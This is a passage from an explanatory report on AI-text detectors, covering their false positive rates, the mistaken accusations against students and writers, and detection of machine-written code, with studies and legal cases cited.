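There is less evidence on learners of English. Isley and colleagues found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. However, only 1,580 applicants submitted test scores over the six years. Even if half of them applied before ChatGPT, a rate of 0.8% would mean about six flagged applicants, too few to reveal a moderate gap. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also write better English than most learners. Still, the sample was large enough to reveal a rate close to the 61.2% that Liang and colleagues measured in 2023. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English, or about one text in 3,000. That is three times its general rate, though the company says the difference is not significant.

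### New models

The trained detectors with the fewest false positives can still miss much machine text. In the Epoch AI test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt, and GPTZero missed two. When the models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the passages and GPTZero missed 11%. Both missed about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing.

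Detectors also have to keep up with new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 human abstracts by reducing each one to its key points and writing a new abstract from them. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on the rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers tested on the version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites.

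Text from a new model appears before anyone has trained a classifier on it. Classifiers trained only on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight Meta model. Classifiers trained on newer versions can also miss older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three newest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

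An institution could run all 23 classifiers and flag an abstract if at least one of them flags it. This rule caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If each classifier wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts and their errors were independent, the figure would be 1 − 0.99²³, or 20.6%. It was lower because some classifiers flagged the same abstracts. A single classifier trained on all the versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

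Pangram had even fewer false positives but more misses. Version 3.3.2 flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. This balance protects people who write without AI, but an editor can learn little from a clean result unless someone has tested the detector on current models.

### Whether trained detectors still use predictability

A detector can learn to recognise predictable text without computing perplexity. If the machine examples are more predictable than the human ones, the network can lower its penalty by learning the features of predictable writing, such as common phrases in their usual order. Synthetic mirrors don't remove this clue, because a machine text on the same subject may still be more predictable than the human original. Hard-negative mining works against it by putting predictable human texts that the detector flags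 back into training with the label "human".

Some trained detectors use predictability deliberately. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) averages the outputs of three components. It gives a weight of about 0.55 to a RoBERTa classifier, 0.30 to a score like DetectGPT's, and 0.15 to a classifier based on five features of style, including perplexity. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as also relying on perplexity and burstiness, but Adam and colleagues describe it as a neural network trained on labelled texts.

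The evidence is mixed on whether detectors that don't compute perplexity still rely on predictability. MAGE's errors were mostly on predictable human texts, while the scores of the detectors in the Czech study barely depended on predictability. In the experiment by Nakajima and Mizuno, vocabulary seems to have mattered more. A classifier trained on one version's rewrites did worse on another's the more their word frequencies differed, with a rank correlation of −0.85. A classifier that had learned to recognise predictability in general should have been less affected by a change of vocabulary.

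However, those rewrites may have contained little predictability to learn from. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars missed over two-thirds of every version's rewrites at the same 1% false positive rate, and ranked them only modestly better than chance. So the result doesn't rule out that commercial detectors, which train on many more kinds of text, learn to use predictability where it is informative.

### What a flagged person can check

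Someone whose essay Fast-DetectGPT flags can recompute the score if they know the reference model. Nobody outside GPTZero can inspect its detector this way, because the company keeps the design secret. A flagged person can still ask which version produced the result, but an old check may be impossible to repeat. Adam and Cui count 15 GPTZero releases in 2025, and Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026.

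Adam and colleagues classify human writing that AI has polished as "AI", whereas Adam and Cui's benchmark page classifies it as "mixed". Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the wording of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero had flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64.4% of the reworded versions and GPTZero flagged 37.6%. Those flags correctly identified AI involvement, since the instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, but the research was still the authors' own. A student who used AI only to improve the wording could get the same flag as one who had it write the whole essay.

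The exact text that went into the detector is also worth checking. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from their files, 1,015 verdicts changed, 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

GPTZero can show a writer which sentences most affected its result, such as sentences containing a quotation or a stock phrase, but this isn't evidence of who wrote them.

Two detectors can disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. Such disagreement is a reason to doubt a flag. Agreement supports a flag less strongly than it seems to, because two detectors trained on similar texts can make the same mistake.

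The most direct check is to run the writer's work from before ChatGPT through the same version of the detector. If the detector flags that work too, the writer's style probably triggers false positives.

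## What false accusations cost people

The chance that a flagged student used AI depends on how common machine-written essays are, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and machines wrote 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones produces 900 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so one in eleven flagged students is honest. If machines wrote only 100 of the essays, the same detector produces 90 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so more than half of the flagged students are honest.

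Statisticians call the share of essays that machines wrote the base rate. If b is the base rate, t the share of machine-written essays that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − b) × f / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

For 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 90% of the machine-written ones, this gives:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags if f = 1% | Share wrong if f = 1% | Share wrong if f = 0.1% |
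|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 85 | 5.9% | 0.6% |

The last column is closer to what recent tests found for the best commercial detectors on ordinary English prose.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the base rate. Turnitin (2026) reported that since October 2025 about 15% of the essays submitted to it contained more than 80% AI-generated writing, up from 3% when it launched its detector in April 2023. These numbers come from the detector, so they include its mistakes, and changes to the software may explain part of the rise. In January 2026, the education technology company Packback surveyed nearly 700 students who use its product, and about 5% said they used AI to complete entire assignments.

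*Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) describes a working paper in which a minority of US college students said they used AI for tasks such as writing essays, while most said they knew peers who did. Students may be reluctant to admit their own use, but both answers can be true. If 5% of students use AI this way and each student knows the habits of 50 others, about 92% will know at least one who does.

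An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged depends on the false positive rate and the number of checks, not on how common machine-written essays are. Over a degree with 40 essays, a 1% rate gives a 33% chance of at least one false flag, and a 0.1% rate gives 4%, assuming errors are independent. In practice, a detector that misclassifies a student's style once will probably do so again, so fewer students get flagged but some get flagged repeatedly. Muhlbauer's *Writing Under Surveillance* cites an estimate that a 1% rate would produce 223,500 false flags a year across 22.35 million first-year college essays, assuming humans wrote all of them.

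### What a score of 98% means

Some detectors report how much of a document they attribute to AI. Turnitin, for example, counts essays in which it attributes more than 80% of the writing to AI. A score of 98% from such a detector means that it flagged 98% of the text, not that it is 98% likely to be right.

Other detectors output a probability, but it holds only for the mix of human and machine texts used to calibrate the detector. Suppose a company calibrated its detector on equal numbers of each, and 98% of the texts that scored 98% were machine-written. That score is 49 times as common among machine texts as among human ones. In a class where machines wrote 10% of the essays, the odds that an essay is machine-written are 1 to 9 before the check and 49 to 9 after a score of 98%, which is a probability of 84%. In a class where machines wrote 1%, the same score gives odds of 49 to 99, or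 33%.

A high score is not always more trustworthy than a moderate one. In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, the honest writers whom GPTZero flagged had scores above 90%.

In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane ran a passage from her own 2019 book through a detector, which reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it. The book's date was better evidence of who wrote it than the score. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) suggests the book may have been in a model's training data, a problem that also affects the Declaration of Independence.

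Even a correct flag doesn't establish misconduct, because some courses allow students to tidy up a draft with AI. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, points out that plagiarism software can show the matching source, whereas an AI detector offers nothing to check beyond its own statistics. The centre also warns of automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more authoritative than it is, which can affect even people who know the tool's limits.

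### Students who challenged a finding

The most detailed public record of a disputed flag concerns Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York. In November 2024, his history professor gave his essay a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to Newsday, the university thought the essay was "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring he receives for them. He denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which both gave it 0%.

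Adelphi found its student Orion Newby responsible for AI plagiarism and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, his professor emailed him that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and that its system seemed to hold students responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed, but the official who had issued the finding rejected the appeal two days later. His parents then learned that a second alleged offence could get him expelled, and hired a lawyer, as CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports.

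*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from Newby's record. The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, that it had ignored the other two detectors' results, and that an appeal to the original decision-maker was not meaningful. The ruling concerned Adelphi's evidence and procedure and left open who wrote the essay, although CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not used AI. The detectors' scores, one of 100% and two of 0%, can't settle who wrote it either. The case took 14 months, and the court did not grant Newby's request for his tuition and costs.

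In England and Wales, students can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). It published summaries of six cases involving AI on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In one of them, *AI and academic misconduct*, a university gave an autistic student zero for an essay. The student said that the detection software had also flagged an earlier essay, and that the university had accepted it as the student's own work. In addition to using the detector, the panel had compared the essay with the student's other writing, but it had not shared all of that evidence or properly considered the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

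In another case, Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment. The university recorded that the student had admitted in an oral examination to translating and paraphrasing with AI. It lowered their overall degree mark by 10% and made them retake the module. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had said only that they used Google to find synonyms. The university also had not asked for drafts, which its own procedures required, or considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to consider the allegations again, but judged its finding of collusion reasonable because someone else had helped the student more than the proofreading rules allowed.

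A third student got zero after a Turnitin flag and a viva that tested knowledge of the subject but not how the student had done the work. The student said they had forgotten details because so much time had passed since submission. The OIA also upheld this student's complaint, because the university had shared none of its evidence before the viva.

Some complaints failed. One student, who had not declared using AI, told examiners that it had helped write a dissertation, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint. An MBA student used a detector to argue that AI had written part of the feedback on a dissertation. The university replied that its markers had followed a set template, and the OIA rejected this complaint too. Template prose is highly predictable, so a detector flag on it is weak evidence of AI use, whether a marker or a student wrote it.

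*Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) describes a University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work and won an appeal. At the University of Michigan, a student received disciplinary probation and had to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She sued in February 2026, arguing that instructors could mistake writing traits related to her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder for AI. According to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), the judge refused in July to let her sue under a pseudonym. To continue, she must therefore publicly attach her name to the accusation and her diagnoses. The court had not yet ruled on whether the university treated her unfairly.

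### Evidence that someone can check

False references are a different kind of evidence, because anyone can look them up. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes three AI cases that the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, ruled on in summer 2026. In one, a marketing student at the University of Groningen had submitted a thesis with invented entries in its reference list. He said the errors appeared when he asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and he produced an earlier version without them.

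The university still found fraud, partly because it believed the student had also invented three sources that were cited in the main text but missing from the reference list. The judge searched for them and found a relevant source matching each citation's author and year. The court cleared this student but not the other two. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, giving fabricated references as a reason.

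Neither dispute depended on a detector score. The Groningen case shows that examiners can also misread false references, but the student there could refute the accusation with a search engine, whereas Newby had no comparable way to refute a score of 100%.

### Writers and their editors

Outside universities, writers often can't appeal, because a client or editor can reject work without giving a reason. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that she sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw said she had written all of it herself. The client paid for the sample but hired someone else for the full book proposal. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags, while the client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, or whether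 the flags were wrong.

Farr's *My op-ed was flagged as AI. It wasn't* gives a similar first-person account from public relations. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* mentions conflicts between friends and death threats over suspected AI use. Some of those suspicions were correct, however, and many came from readers' impressions rather than from software.

AI detection is spreading in publishing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* reports that Pangram now works with PubShield, which scans manuscripts, and NewsGuard, which rates news outlets. When the newsletter platform Substack introduced an AI checker, some of its writers called it a witch hunt. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* quotes the response of Substack's head, Chris Best, that writers are free to use AI but people "should know what they're getting". Substack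 also lets writers post a statement about how they work, which at least one critic welcomed.

### Who says they have been accused

In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, about 10% of teenagers said someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated. The figure was 20% for Black teenagers, 10% for Latino teenagers and 7% for white teenagers (Klein, 2024, *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI*).

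The survey relies on teenagers' memories of being accused, and some who had used AI may have denied it. It also doesn't distinguish accusations based on a wrong detector score from those based only on a teacher's suspicion. The gap between Black and white teenagers could therefore come from biased detectors, biased teachers, or a difference in how often schools check. It is still large enough to give schools a reason to record whom they investigate and how each case ends.

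Other surveys measure students' fear of being accused. YouGov polled 2,373 UK students for Studiosity, which sells student support. *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students*, in Times Higher Education, reports that 60% felt stress while using AI tools, and that international students were twice as likely as others to report "a lot" of it. Among the reasons, 52% cited the prospect of being wrongly accused of cheating. In Packback's survey, three in four students were at least moderately concerned about a wrongful accusation. Both companies sell alternatives to policing students with detectors, and fear can extend well beyond the people who have been through a case.

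International students may have more reason to worry, but they also use AI more. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* reports on a study at seven UK universities, where 32% of students did not use AI for their studies, while 32% of non-native English speakers used it daily and another 34% weekly. If more of them also submit AI-written text, a larger share of the flags in this group will be correct. An honest student in the group is then more likely to face a teacher who expects the flag to be right.

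### Drafts, recordings and missing commas

Many students now collect evidence before anyone accuses them. Muhlbauer describes students at the City University of New York advising each other on Reddit to document their writing process, compare detector scores and prepare to explain their essays aloud. A student at LaGuardia Community College offered to assemble version histories after an instructor decided the student's written English was too polished to match their speech. The instructor eventually dropped the accusation but warned the student about Grammarly and the thesaurus.

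Such records help only if someone looks at them. An earlier draft was central to the Groningen student's defence, but two of the English universities failed to consider drafts or notes properly. A version history is not conclusive either, since a person can retype a chatbot's answer slowly and with corrections. The Kentucky centre notes that documenting every step also takes students' time and attention away from the assignment.

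Others change how they write. McGraw told NPR that she now avoids certain words and sentence structures, has given up the em dash, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. A student at Hunter College worried that revising a long paper to satisfy a detector would make it less mature.

Adding mistakes to avoid being flagged may not work well. Mistakes raise perplexity, so a few might help against a detector that measures only predictability, but a missing comma may not change a trained detector's score. These accounts also come from individuals, so they don't show how many writers have changed their style or whether those who did are flagged less often. Measuring this would require writing by the same people from before and after they began to worry about detectors, with some assurance that they had not used AI for either.

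### Whether to use detectors at all

Several universities have turned off Turnitin's AI detection. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, lists two campuses of the University of California in 2024, the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026. The University of Kentucky has no licence for a detector, and its teaching centre advises against using one for assessment. The centre also objects on legal grounds that uploading an essay to an outside service may disclose private information, and that without a contract the university needs the student's consent, because the essay is the student's property.

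Part of the case for dropping detectors has weakened since 2023. Aformeziem relies on Liang and colleagues' results from that year, but the best current detectors make far fewer mistakes on most human writing researchers have tested. Mike Perkins, a researcher at British University Vietnam, still calls such tools "not fit for purpose" in a report by Michigan Public (2025), which found American school districts spending thousands of dollars on them. The objection that a student cannot inspect or rebut a score applies even to an accurate detector.

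Other institutions keep detectors as one piece of evidence among several. In *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, the law firm Steptoe calls them useful but says that universities should not treat them as decisive and should let students challenge the results. The OIA doesn't ban detectors in its guidance, but tells universities to consider their limits and possible bias. Aformeziem writes that UK universities often base misconduct proceedings on scores alone, though Turnitin's chief product officer has said they should not.

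A second piece of evidence can make a large difference. With the detector from the start of this section and a base rate of 1%, a flagged essay has a 48% chance of being machine-written. If 60% of students who submitted a machine's essay fail to explain it in a viva, compared with 10% of those who wrote their own (both figures are invented), then failing the viva raises that chance to 85% and passing lowers it to 29%. But this works only if the viva is fair. More honest students will fail if months have passed or they are anxious, which makes failure weaker evidence. The second piece of evidence must also be independent of the first. A teacher who has already seen a detector score of 98% may judge the same answers more harshly.

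Without detectors, more machine writing would go unnoticed, which would also harm students who write their own essays, because they compete for grades with those who don't. In a College Board (2026) survey of more than 3,000 faculty members, 74% reported that students were using AI to write essays. In *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*, Borek (2026), a senior director at Turnitin, says that heavy, inappropriate use is a minority behaviour and that teachers who feel certain about an essay may be wrong. Her view is compatible with Turnitin's figure of 15%, which is a minority but still about one essay in seven.

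Editors lose time to AI submissions. Monthly submissions to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* were about 1,100 in 2021 and had doubled by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed the submission portal to everyone, including human writers. He estimates that AI submissions have added 30% to his workload. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors himself, but he told NPR that they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He thinks editors should reject suspicious submissions but never accuse the writers. This protects writers' reputations, but a writer who is wrongly flagged may never find out. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns that a false positive can lose an author a contract and a false negative can damage readers' trust in publishers.

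Instructors can still suspect students without detection software. The instructor at LaGuardia relied on an impression of the student's English. A university that drops its detector may end up with more judgments of that kind, and their false positive rate is usually unknown.

Aformeziem and the Kentucky centre would rather change the assignments, with staged submissions, more writing in class and conversations about the work. In a comment on Aformeziem's article, Charles Knight objects that the problem is economic, because take-home essays are cheaper to run than methods that resist AI. He also doubts that notes and documentation work. Aformeziem concedes that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student, and says universities bought detection software for this reason.

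## Code, where human work is already predictable

Program code is far more predictable than English, even when people write all of it. Hindle, Barr and colleagues measured this in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2016) using n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. They trained the models on 90% of each collection and scored the remaining 10%. English averaged just under 8 bits of surprise per token. Ten Java projects averaged much less, in some cases under 2 bits. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the gap at 3 to 4 bits, which makes Java 8 to 16 times as predictable as English.

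Grammar partly explains why code is more predictable than English, since an opening bracket needs a closing one and a Java statement ends with a semicolon. But Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, found that Java remained more repetitive than English after they removed keywords, operators and punctuation. They conclude that programmers also choose familiar forms, perhaps because code takes so much effort to read and write. They found similar repetition in legal and technical English and in the writing of people learning English.

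Each project also has its own coding patterns. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on part of one Java project, it always predicted the rest of that project better than it predicted the other nine. Programmers who follow their team's conventions therefore write code that is more predictable to any model trained on the project.

### Forced tokens and free ones

These two lines leave very different amounts of choice:

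```
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
int lateFee = daysOverdue * 25; // in cents
```

After `for (i = 0; i < 10;`, almost any programmer or model would continue with `i++) {`. If a model gives those four tokens probabilities of 98%, 97%, 99% and 95%, they carry 0.16 bits of surprise in total and provide almost no evidence of who wrote them. In the second line, the programmer could have called the fee `penalty`, stored the 25 under a name, left out the spaces around the asterisk, or skipped the comment. The programmer was also free to choose the name `daysOverdue` when it first appeared, but a model can now copy it from earlier in the file.

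Forced tokens weaken Fast-DetectGPT too, even though it corrects for entropy. In the earlier three-option example, text that always took the most likely option scored 6.3 over 100 tokens. If only 20 of the 100 tokens offer that choice and the rest are forced, the score falls to 2.8.

Names look like a promising place to find a signal. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites research in which the names of variables and functions accounted for most of code's unpredictability. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Between Lines of Code*, found the largest differences between people and machines elsewhere. They took 10,000 Python functions from open-source projects and had CodeLlama 7B, an open model for code, write its own versions at a temperature of 0.2. The average surprise per token, apparently in natural logarithms, was as follows:

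| Kind of token | Human | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces and line breaks | 2.74 | 1.13 | 1.61 |
| Comments | 3.03 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Operators | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Literal values | 1.36 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Brackets and punctuation | 1.64 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Keywords | 2.13 | 1.70 | 0.43 |
| Names | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| All tokens | 1.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Names were the least surprising tokens, probably because a language model can use names from earlier in the code, while an n-gram model uses only the last few tokens. Much of the gap came from the low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the overall difference shrank to 0.29 and the difference for names to 0.09, but the difference for spacing was still 0.68.

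That makes layout the best clue, but it is easily erased. Many teams run an automatic formatter, which rewrites everyone's spacing to one standard and removes the irregular layout that would have set human code apart.

### How DetectCodeGPT uses spacing

Shi and colleagues based their detector, DetectCodeGPT, on this clue. Like DetectGPT, it compares a sample with altered copies, but it makes the copies by inserting random spaces or blank lines instead of having a second model replace words. Replacing a word can easily break a program, for example by putting in the wrong variable, and a broken program looks unnatural whether a person or a machine wrote the original.

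The detector makes 50 copies. In each one it either adds spaces at half of the possible places, three on average, or adds blank lines after half of the lines, two on average. It then computes

ratio = average log-rank of the copies / log-rank of the original.

Suppose a program has an average log-rank of 0.32, and copies of it with random spacing average 0.80. The ratio is 2.5, which suggests a machine wrote it. If another program starts at 0.81 and its copies average 1.22, the ratio is only 1.5, which suggests a person wrote it. Random spacing raises the log-rank less when the layout is already irregular.

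In tests on Python functions by six open models with up to 7 billion parameters, DetectCodeGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for log-rank alone and 0.64 for DetectGPT. Its average was 0.91 at a temperature of 0.2 but only 0.75 at a temperature of 1. The model that wrote the code also scored it in these tests, which helps a detector. Scoring with a different model often lowered the AUROC only modestly. For example, when StarCoder did the scoring, the AUROC was 0.93 on its own code and 0.87 on CodeLlama's.

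Shi and colleagues also show a function by a human programmer that DetectCodeGPT and two rival methods all flagged as machine-written. The function has regular spacing and blank lines between its parts. This is only one example, and the study reports no error rate, but style guides recommend this kind of formatting.

### Eight programming languages

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a study they revised in 2025, tested predictability scores on more languages. They chose 729 programming puzzles and collected two human solutions and two by GPT-3.5 for each puzzle in each of eight languages. For each language they sampled 500 solutions of each kind and tried eight scores with six reference models. The table shows the best AUROC in each language, along with the AUROC of GPTSniffer, a detector trained on labelled code:

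| Language | Best predictability score | GPTSniffer |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.921 | 0.996 |
| C | 0.904 | 0.991 |
| C# | 0.901 | 0.982 |
| Rust | 0.897 | 0.986 |
| Java | 0.855 | 0.961 |
| Ruby | 0.734 | 0.933 |
| Go | 0.727 | 0.942 |
| Python | 0.639 | 0.952 |

These figures are optimistic, because each is the best of 48 combinations tested on the same data. In Rust, plain log-likelihood reached 0.897 with one reference model and 0.391, which is worse than guessing, with another.

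Xu and colleagues suggest that C and C++ programmers have to write themselves what Python already provides, which leaves more room for personal style. They also point out that extra spaces can break a Python program, because indentation is part of Python's grammar. That can't be the whole explanation, since DetectCodeGPT averaged 0.83 on Python in the tests by Shi and colleagues. Those tests used functions from real projects and small models that scored their own output, while Xu and colleagues used puzzles and a commercial generator.

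Short programs were harder to classify. The best AUROC was 0.70 for solutions of up to 20 lines and 0.88 for those over 50. The first few tokens of any program are hard to predict, and in a short program they make up more of the average. Also, 75% of GPT-3.5's programs had fewer than 30 lines, compared with 35% of the human ones. A rule that flagged everything under 30 lines would have an AUROC of about 0.70 on the full collection, higher than the best predictability score for Python. This difference in length may explain some of GPTSniffer's success, because the language comparison didn't control for length.

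GPTSniffer did worse on unfamiliar generators. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 on GPT-3.5's code to 0.75 on Gemini 1.0's, while the AUROC of the best predictability scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 for all four generators in the study. This consistency is the main argument for using predictability to detect machine-written code, though all four models are now old.

A detector that takes 10 seconds or so per program can still be practical for a large course. Methods that insert spaces, such as DetectCodeGPT, took 10 to 13 seconds per program on average, DetectGPT took about 150 to 170, and GPTSniffer took about a hundredth of a second. For a course with 500 students and 13 assignments, DetectCodeGPT could check every program in about a day on one graphics processor, while DetectGPT would need at least 11 days.

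### Tests of existing detectors

Early studies tried detectors built for prose. In *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024) ran GPTZero, Sapling, DetectGPT, GLTR and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on Python solutions to 5,069 problems, and all five did poorly. In *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024) got similar results in Java, C++ and Python with four generators. GPTSniffer also did not generalize to new languages and tasks. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports the same difficulty with seven text detectors.

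Detectors still do poorly on larger and newer tests. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million programs in nine languages, with code from 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of software as well. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to success on human and machine code. Random guessing scored 45.7, Fast-DetectGPT 45.0, and the trained neural networks 25.5 to 34.1. The detectors averaged 63 on familiar material, 42 on new languages and about 20 on new kinds of software.

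The errors mainly affected people. All the detectors wrongly flagged some of the same human programs, while at least one detector caught each machine program. Six of the simpler detectors each scored 18.0, the score a detector gets by giving every program the rarer label. Since they too misclassified human programs, that label was probably "AI". When Orel and colleagues inspected the human programs that every detector had flagged, they found no consistent signs of machine style. They think the programs were unlike the human code in the training set. If so, a trained detector can flag a programmer for writing unfamiliar code, whereas perplexity is supposed to identify code that is too predictable.

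In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) reports that DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer labelled almost every program as AI-generated. Djire attributes this to detectors becoming obsolete as generators change, but a badly placed threshold seems a likelier cause, because the generators included StarCoder and Code Llama, on which DetectCodeGPT had done well in 2024. The study used only 18 human-written programs. It is also unclear which method the study tested as DetectCodeGPT, because the paper cites a different detector as its source.

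Djire also asked general language models to judge whether a person or a machine wrote each program. Without hints, GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the generator, and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 33% to 71% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right 8% of the time on one generator's code, so it told the two groups apart almost perfectly but swapped the labels. Neither 2026 study included code by the leading models of late 2026.

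### Programming courses

Beginners' assignments combine several of these difficulties, because the programs are short, everyone solves the same problem, and students are supposed to imitate the examples from class. Instructors have few tools and often rely on impressions. *Editrail* (2026) quotes one instructor who said AI code is often "too beautiful and concise" for a student's work, but that description could also fit a good student's code.

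*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in Purdue University's C programming course. It examines the copies of a student's work that the course server saves at every test run. It adds points for features of C that the course hasn't taught, for unusual style, and for bursts of at least 30 new lines at 15 or more lines a minute. It gives less weight to features that many classmates use. Unlike a perplexity detector, which flags code for being too predictable, this system raises a student's score for code that is unusual in that class.

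Three staff members each spent about eight hours reviewing the students with the highest scores in spring 2026. They found enough evidence to flag 267 of 584 students, or 45.7%, and cleared four of the 150 highest scorers. Some of the four had pasted in text from the assignment, and others used untaught features so consistently that they had probably programmed before. By policy, a high score alone is never evidence of misconduct.

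Nobody knows how many of the 267 had used AI. They averaged 61.9% on supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the others, but students who struggle with C may use AI more and do worse in exams anyway. The scores from before ChatGPT are better evidence. The class average was 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, against 11.9 in 2026, so ordinary student code rarely scores high. But staff didn't review the earlier students by hand, so there is no false positive rate to compare with other detectors' rates.

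A student and teacher can discuss a comparison with other programs, just as they can discuss a saved history. *Same Same But Different* (2025) found that AI-generated programs are more alike in structure than human ones, and suggests that instructors add some AI-generated programs to the set their plagiarism software compares. An accused student can then look at the match and argue that the assignment allowed only one sensible solution.

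### Hiring tests and professional work

Hiring tests often use short, standard problems, where predictability scores are weakest. The study by Pan and colleagues comes closest to this setting. Its human samples include answers to common interview questions and 1,725 solutions from LeetCode, a site where many programmers practise for interviews. Candidates who have practised may reproduce a well-known solution from memory, and that solution was probably in the reference model's training data too. The employer then can't tell from a flag whether a candidate prepared or cheated. Asking the candidate to explain or change the program would test what the employer wants to know. Instructors in the *Editrail* study say that students who don't understand their AI-generated code struggle to explain it.

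Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 500 American developers in which 92% used AI-generated code. Much of this professional code is neither purely human nor purely AI, because a person edits a model's draft or a model completes a person's. In a test by Orel and colleagues that sorted programs into four categories, the best detector recognised 39% of such hybrid programs and labelled 58% of them as entirely AI. It also put 23% of purely human programs in one of the other categories.

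Suppose AI helped to write 900 of a company's 1,000 programs, and a detector catches 60% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. The detector makes 540 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so 98% of its flags are right. But the company could have guessed "AI" every time and been right 90% of the time. AI also helped to write 360 of the 450 programs that the detector doesn't flag, so even a programmer whose work isn't flagged has probably used AI.

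## Images: too easy for the generator, or too strange for a model of photographs

Most image generators don't calculate the probability of each pixel given the pixels before it, the way language models do for tokens. Diffusion models, the most common kind, start from random noise and remove it from the whole picture over many steps. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* that a few generators build pictures piece by piece, but that the most popular ones at the time offered nothing like a next-token probability.

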